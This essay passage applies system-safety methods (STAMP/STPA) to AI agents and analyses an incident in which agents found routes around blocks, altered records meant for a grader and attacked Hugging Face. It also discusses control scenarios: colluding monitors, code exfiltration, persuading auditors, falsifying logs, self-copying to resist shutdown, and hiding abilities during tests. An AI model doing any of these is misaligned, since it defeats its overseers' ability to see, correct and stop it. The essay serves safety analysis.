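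The NTSB traced the Tempe crash through Uber's management to the state government but did not ask how Uber had trained its software. OpenAI examined training in detail but said little about its managers. The METR team could not properly examine either training or management. No independent investigator has yet published an account of an agent incident that covers both the model and the organization.

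Australia has gone furthest toward requiring companies to report AI incidents. At the October hearing, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In November the government accepted the 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include mandatory incident reports within set time limits and a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A planned regulator would evaluate models independently and impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Until a law passes, companies decide whether to disclose incidents.

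Infobae reports that the government's announcement did not say how long the time limits are or define when a model is out of control. The definition will matter because a duty to report only harm to outsiders would have covered the Medicare breach once OpenAI found it, but not the messages on OpenAI's server in May, which were the earliest chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

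## Whether the lessons carry over to capable AI agents

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack resembles what went wrong at Uber and NEDA, but the agents' behavior was less familiar. When OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had been using, they found another. A sepsis score doesn't find a way around a hospital's decision to raise its alert threshold. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

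### Why the same failures should recur

The argument that the earlier lessons still apply has four premises:

1. Organizations deploy AI agents, often get the underlying models from vendors, and rely on people to supervise them.
2. Supervision works only if the supervisors can see what an agent is doing, understand it and stop it in time.
3. Any of these can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an alert that nobody owns or an update that nobody announces.
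4. Such failures have already occurred around driving software, sepsis scores and chatbots, which have little in common technically.

The failures found in deployed AI will probably occur around agents too, and methods for finding them will stay useful. The argument for this is good, but it doesn't show that these failures will be the main causes of harm from agents.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe argues from Leveson's rule that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. Flying remains safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes. By this reasoning, people can tolerate an agent's occasional bad action if the system around it prevents the harm.

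Dobbe thinks general-purpose models make a safe system very hard to design. Software has no physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody can state what it should or should not do. When companies build products on another company's model, the programmers are also further removed from the people who know where the product will be used. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler, narrower models for much safety-critical work.

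In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem". They want engineers to treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check it from outside, with enough layers of defense that no single failure causes an accident. If they are right, our ignorance of what happens inside a model is a reason to use systems engineering.

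Bloomfield and Rushby's case for external checks is weakest for AI agents. A self-driving car has plenty of conventional software around its AI, and engineers can verify that software, but an agent may be little more than a general language model with instructions and tools. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behavior is hard to specify and check for in such systems, and that the checking will probably need more AI.

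### Why agents may be different

Earlier analyses took the AI component's behavior as given. Epic's original score applied the same weights whatever threshold a hospital chose, and Uber's software did not search for a way around its braking limit. Retraining could change a model, as in Dobbe's example of predictive policing, but only after people had fed it new data. An agent, however, can respond to a safeguard during a task by trying another route when one fails, an ability that also makes it useful.

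Repeated attempts can defeat safeguards that rarely fail. Suppose two safeguards each miss one bad action in 100, independently of each other. A single bad action then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. If 1,000 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The chance would be higher if the agents learned from failed attempts or told one another what had worked.

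Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without knowing that it will, from misalignment, in which it does something it knows the developer did not intend. DeepMind expects standard safety engineering, such as testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes. It says the main driver of risk from misalignment is that the "AI is an adversary", and it concentrates its work on misalignment and on deliberate misuse by people.

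That is a narrow picture of safety engineering, since much of Leveson's work concerns accidents that testing the parts would not have prevented. DeepMind also has a category for structural risks, driven by incentives and culture, which is closer to what she studies. But DeepMind's main point, that an engineer who has planned for errors may not have planned for an opponent, still holds.

A 2026 essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, accepts her framework but argues that AI is special because a capable AI can "act back" on every level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. Its author used to model loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI safety institute. A company relies on logs to see what its agent is doing, so an agent that falsified them could hide its actions from the company. An agent that copied itself elsewhere would be harder to shut down.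 AI could also help lobby the regulator above the company. The author concludes that this may turn safety into a security problem, in which engineers must expect someone or something to look for weaknesses.

Testing is also less informative if an agent can recognize a test. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical AIs. One behaves well during evaluation but pursues a different objective in use. The other hides some of its abilities, so its developer builds safeguards for a weaker system. OpenAI's agents did alter records that they expected a grader to read, so developers have some reason to worry.

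The best argument that the lessons carry over is that system safety has always dealt with people, who also change their behavior in response to safeguards. A test driver who knows that supervisors watch the recordings will probably behave better, and an employee under pressure may find a way around a rule. Barrett and colleagues point out that humans and AI systems are both opaque and can both deceive, and that a chief executive already controls an organization of thousands that is collectively far more capable than she is. They add that AI may differ in kind in its speed, how hard it optimizes and how far its deception can scale. Employees who conspire also risk their jobs and their freedom, and it is not clear what would deter an AI agent in the same way.

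System-safety analysis therefore still applies despite the objection. But analysts should treat a capable agent less like a valve and more like an employee who works fast, never tires, and may not be loyal.

### STPA applied to a calendar agent

Several researchers have tried to use STPA on agents. The analyst first lists the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst asks how each control action (a command from a controller to whatever it controls) could lead to a hazard, considering four cases: the action is missing, it happens and causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen.

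*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a work calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attack on the system, sends a notification that reveals what the appointment is for.

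In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considers a more serious case, in which an agent doing research inside an AI company might send the company's code to outsiders. The table applies the four prompts to one control action from each example.

| Prompt | Calendar agent emails the attendees | Safety team shuts down the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Bob does not learn that the meeting has moved | The team does nothing while code leaves the company |
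| Happens and causes a hazard | The email reveals the medical appointment | The team stops useful work although no code has left |
| Wrong time or order | The email arrives after Bob has gone to the meeting | The team waits after detecting an attempt |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because sending is a single act | The team keeps the agent off long after fixing the problem |

The email to Bob, for example, reveals the appointment because the tool that lists events returns their full details, so the title is in the text the agent works from when it writes. Nothing marks the title as private, and nothing checks the email against what Bob is allowed to know. The user approved the new meeting time but did not approve the wording of the email.

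Doshi and colleagues turn this analysis into rules precise enough for a computer to enforce. An event's details are private from everyone not attending it, and an email must leave out anything its recipient is not allowed to see. After every change, the agent must send one email to each attendee. A program outside the agent would check each use of a tool, block what the rules forbid and ask the user only about unclear or high-stakes cases, because constant requests for approval could cause something like alert fatigue.

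The researchers then described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for modeling systems in formal logic. Alloy's software checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people with the rules in place.

This guarantee applies only to the formal model, because the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. It also requires correct privacy labels and no unguarded way out, such as OpenAI's shared server. Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents are easier to secure, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Their method therefore suits a calendar assistant much better than the agents that attacked Hugging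 Face.

### STPA applied to an agent nobody trusts

Mylius starts from research on "AI control", which designs safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them. He therefore drops the assumption that the component does not respond to its safeguards. In his scenario, a weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the research agent both review the agent's work, though the copy might collude with the original. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor, and a safety team can shut everything down.

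Mylius listed 18 hazards, developed one of them, and explored four unsafe control actions in detail. In the delayed shutdown scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out code but lets the agent finish an important project under closer monitoring. The research leaders want the results, the team lacks the authority to overrule them, and the decision-makers underestimate how much harm a leak would do. In another scenario, the agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious work. That requires a persuasive agent, but also a way for it to reach the auditor and a company that never rotates its auditors.

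About a year after Mylius first published this analysis, OpenAI's staff let the June run continue despite a warning. The resemblance is limited evidence in the analysis's favor. Analysts using STPA consider whether someone might omit or delay each command, so any competent analysis would include a failure to stop the agent. OpenAI has not explained why its staff let the run continue, so nobody can check whether Mylius anticipated their reasons.

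He concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. His study shows that STPA produces plausible causes, but it offers less evidence that other methods would miss them, because he compared his results only with a published sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also had no access to a real company's system. He recommends that AI companies pilot STPA, compare the results with the hazards they already know about, and record the cost.

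The closest thing to a field trial that he cites is a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA. They found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The modest effort required is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and one of the two people who reported it co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

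Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and finds that the tool might fail to log a call to the model, change its own governing rules between runs or email a report with unresolved errors. The paper says classical STPA never raises these hazards, but it finds them using STPA's four standard prompts, so the new step was to include the tool in the system under analysis.

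### Loss of control as a failure of a control loop

AI researchers usually reserve the phrase "loss of control" for an extreme outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In STAMP the idea is much broader and covers any accident. Barrett and colleagues use the broader idea to organize the possible causes of the extreme outcome. They take each part of a control loop in turn and ask how an AI in the controlled process could make it fail. Their scenarios include these:

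- People recognize that they should switch the AI off but refuse because their business depends on it.
- A government relaxes its rules after a quiet period that was really good luck.
- The AI acts faster than its human controller can respond.
- The controller overestimates the AI and gives it work it cannot do.
- The AI ignores a command that conflicts with its objective.
- The AI ignores a command because obeying would break a safety constraint.

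The first two would apply equally well to a chemical plant or an AI company. The last adds a useful complication because it describes a case in which the machine is right and obeying a command would be dangerous. A designer who required the agent to obey every command would create that hazard.

The framework covers one human controller and one process that contains an AI. It excludes agents that act together, and it mostly leaves out the managers and regulators above the controller. The July attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents and several poor decisions by a company, so the current version would miss much of it. Leaving out management is particularly unfortunate because STAMP is most useful there.

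Barrett and colleagues tested their framework on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to scan chats for bomb threats. They found the framework straightforward to apply, but they had designed it themselves and did not compare it with any other method. They leave open whether it could handle an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a system, the analysis might at least persuade its designers not to build it. They cite Mylius as evidence that STPA works for AI and also thank him for advice, so the two studies offer little independent support for each other.

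Neither study validated its method on a deployed agent. A fair test would give two teams the same planned deployment. One team would use STPA and the other its usual methods. Agents could then try to escape from a contained copy of the deployment, and researchers would check which team had anticipated the routes the agents found. Comparing only the two lists of hazards would favor the team that listed more.

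People are already interested in using these methods for AI, before such a test has been done. In an April 2026 webcast, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) presented STPA as a way to build assurance for systems that include AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers system safety assessment and loss-of-control risk assessment in separate sections, although Barrett and colleagues make a reasonable case for studying them together.

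### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give the people who receive alerts the authority to stop the system | Directly | It concerns staff and company rules, whatever the component is |
| Announce updates and test again after each one | Directly | Agents often run on a vendor's model, which the vendor can change |
| Do not rely on a person to approve every action | Directly | People stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless |
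| Test before deployment | With changed assumptions | An agent may behave differently in a test, so passing means less |
| Collect feedback from the system | With changed assumptions | An agent may alter its own records, so they must be out of its reach |
| Use several layers of defense | With changed assumptions | Agents can search for an action that passes every layer |
| Observe normal work to find dangerous combinations | Perhaps not | A deliberate search can reach gaps that normal work never exposes |
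| Learn from each accident | Perhaps not | A severe enough loss of control may leave no chance to correct it |
| Keep a person in overall charge | Perhaps not | A much more capable AI might outpace or mislead that person |

The last three rows depend heavily on how capable agents become. In July 2026, people could still stop the agents and investigate what they had done, so they could still learn from accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby thought in 2025 that superintelligent systems were remote and that the urgent danger came from AI only a little more powerful than what then existed. The Hugging Face attack fits their view of the urgent danger but gives little evidence about how remote superintelligence is. Their engineering advice does not depend on either judgment.

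The first three lessons concern a company's own staff and suppliers, so the company needs them even if it fully accepts the argument that lessons don't carry over to capable agents. But if it follows all three and ignores that argument, it could still keep its logs where an agent can edit them.

### Whether predicting an agent by its goals gives it a mind

The argument that the lessons do not carry over to capable agents relies on describing those agents in mental terms, as searching for gaps, hiding abilities or treating an overseer as an opponent. DeepMind's distinction between a mistake and misalignment also depends on what the AI "knows". If such descriptions imply a mind, an analyst who uses them cannot also claim to ascribe no beliefs or goals to the AI.

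On one view, calling an AI agent goal-directed does not imply that it has a mind. A thermostat meets Ashby's requirement that a controller have a goal, and few people worry about whether it wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A chess player does this when she assumes that the computer will protect its queen. Calling an agent goal-directed in this sense means predicting that if someone blocks its first route to a result, it will try another. Engineers can test that prediction without settling any question about minds.

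The other answer also draws on Dennett, who argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. If he was right, an engineer who needs the language of beliefs and goals to predict an agent has conceded that the agent has them, even if the engineer calls that language a convenience. The philosopher John Searle rejected this view and distinguished people's real mental states from the "as-if" states that we ascribe to machines. Even if Dennett was right, having beliefs would not by itself show that an agent feels anything.

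Safety engineers can choose safeguards without resolving this dispute, because an agent that finds a gap in its isolation is equally dangerous on either view. But if they describe an agent in mental terms, they need to say what they would observe if the description were true. To test whether an agent knew that the developer had forbidden an action, for example, they could tell some agents about the prohibition and not others, then compare how often each group took the action and how often each altered the record afterwards.
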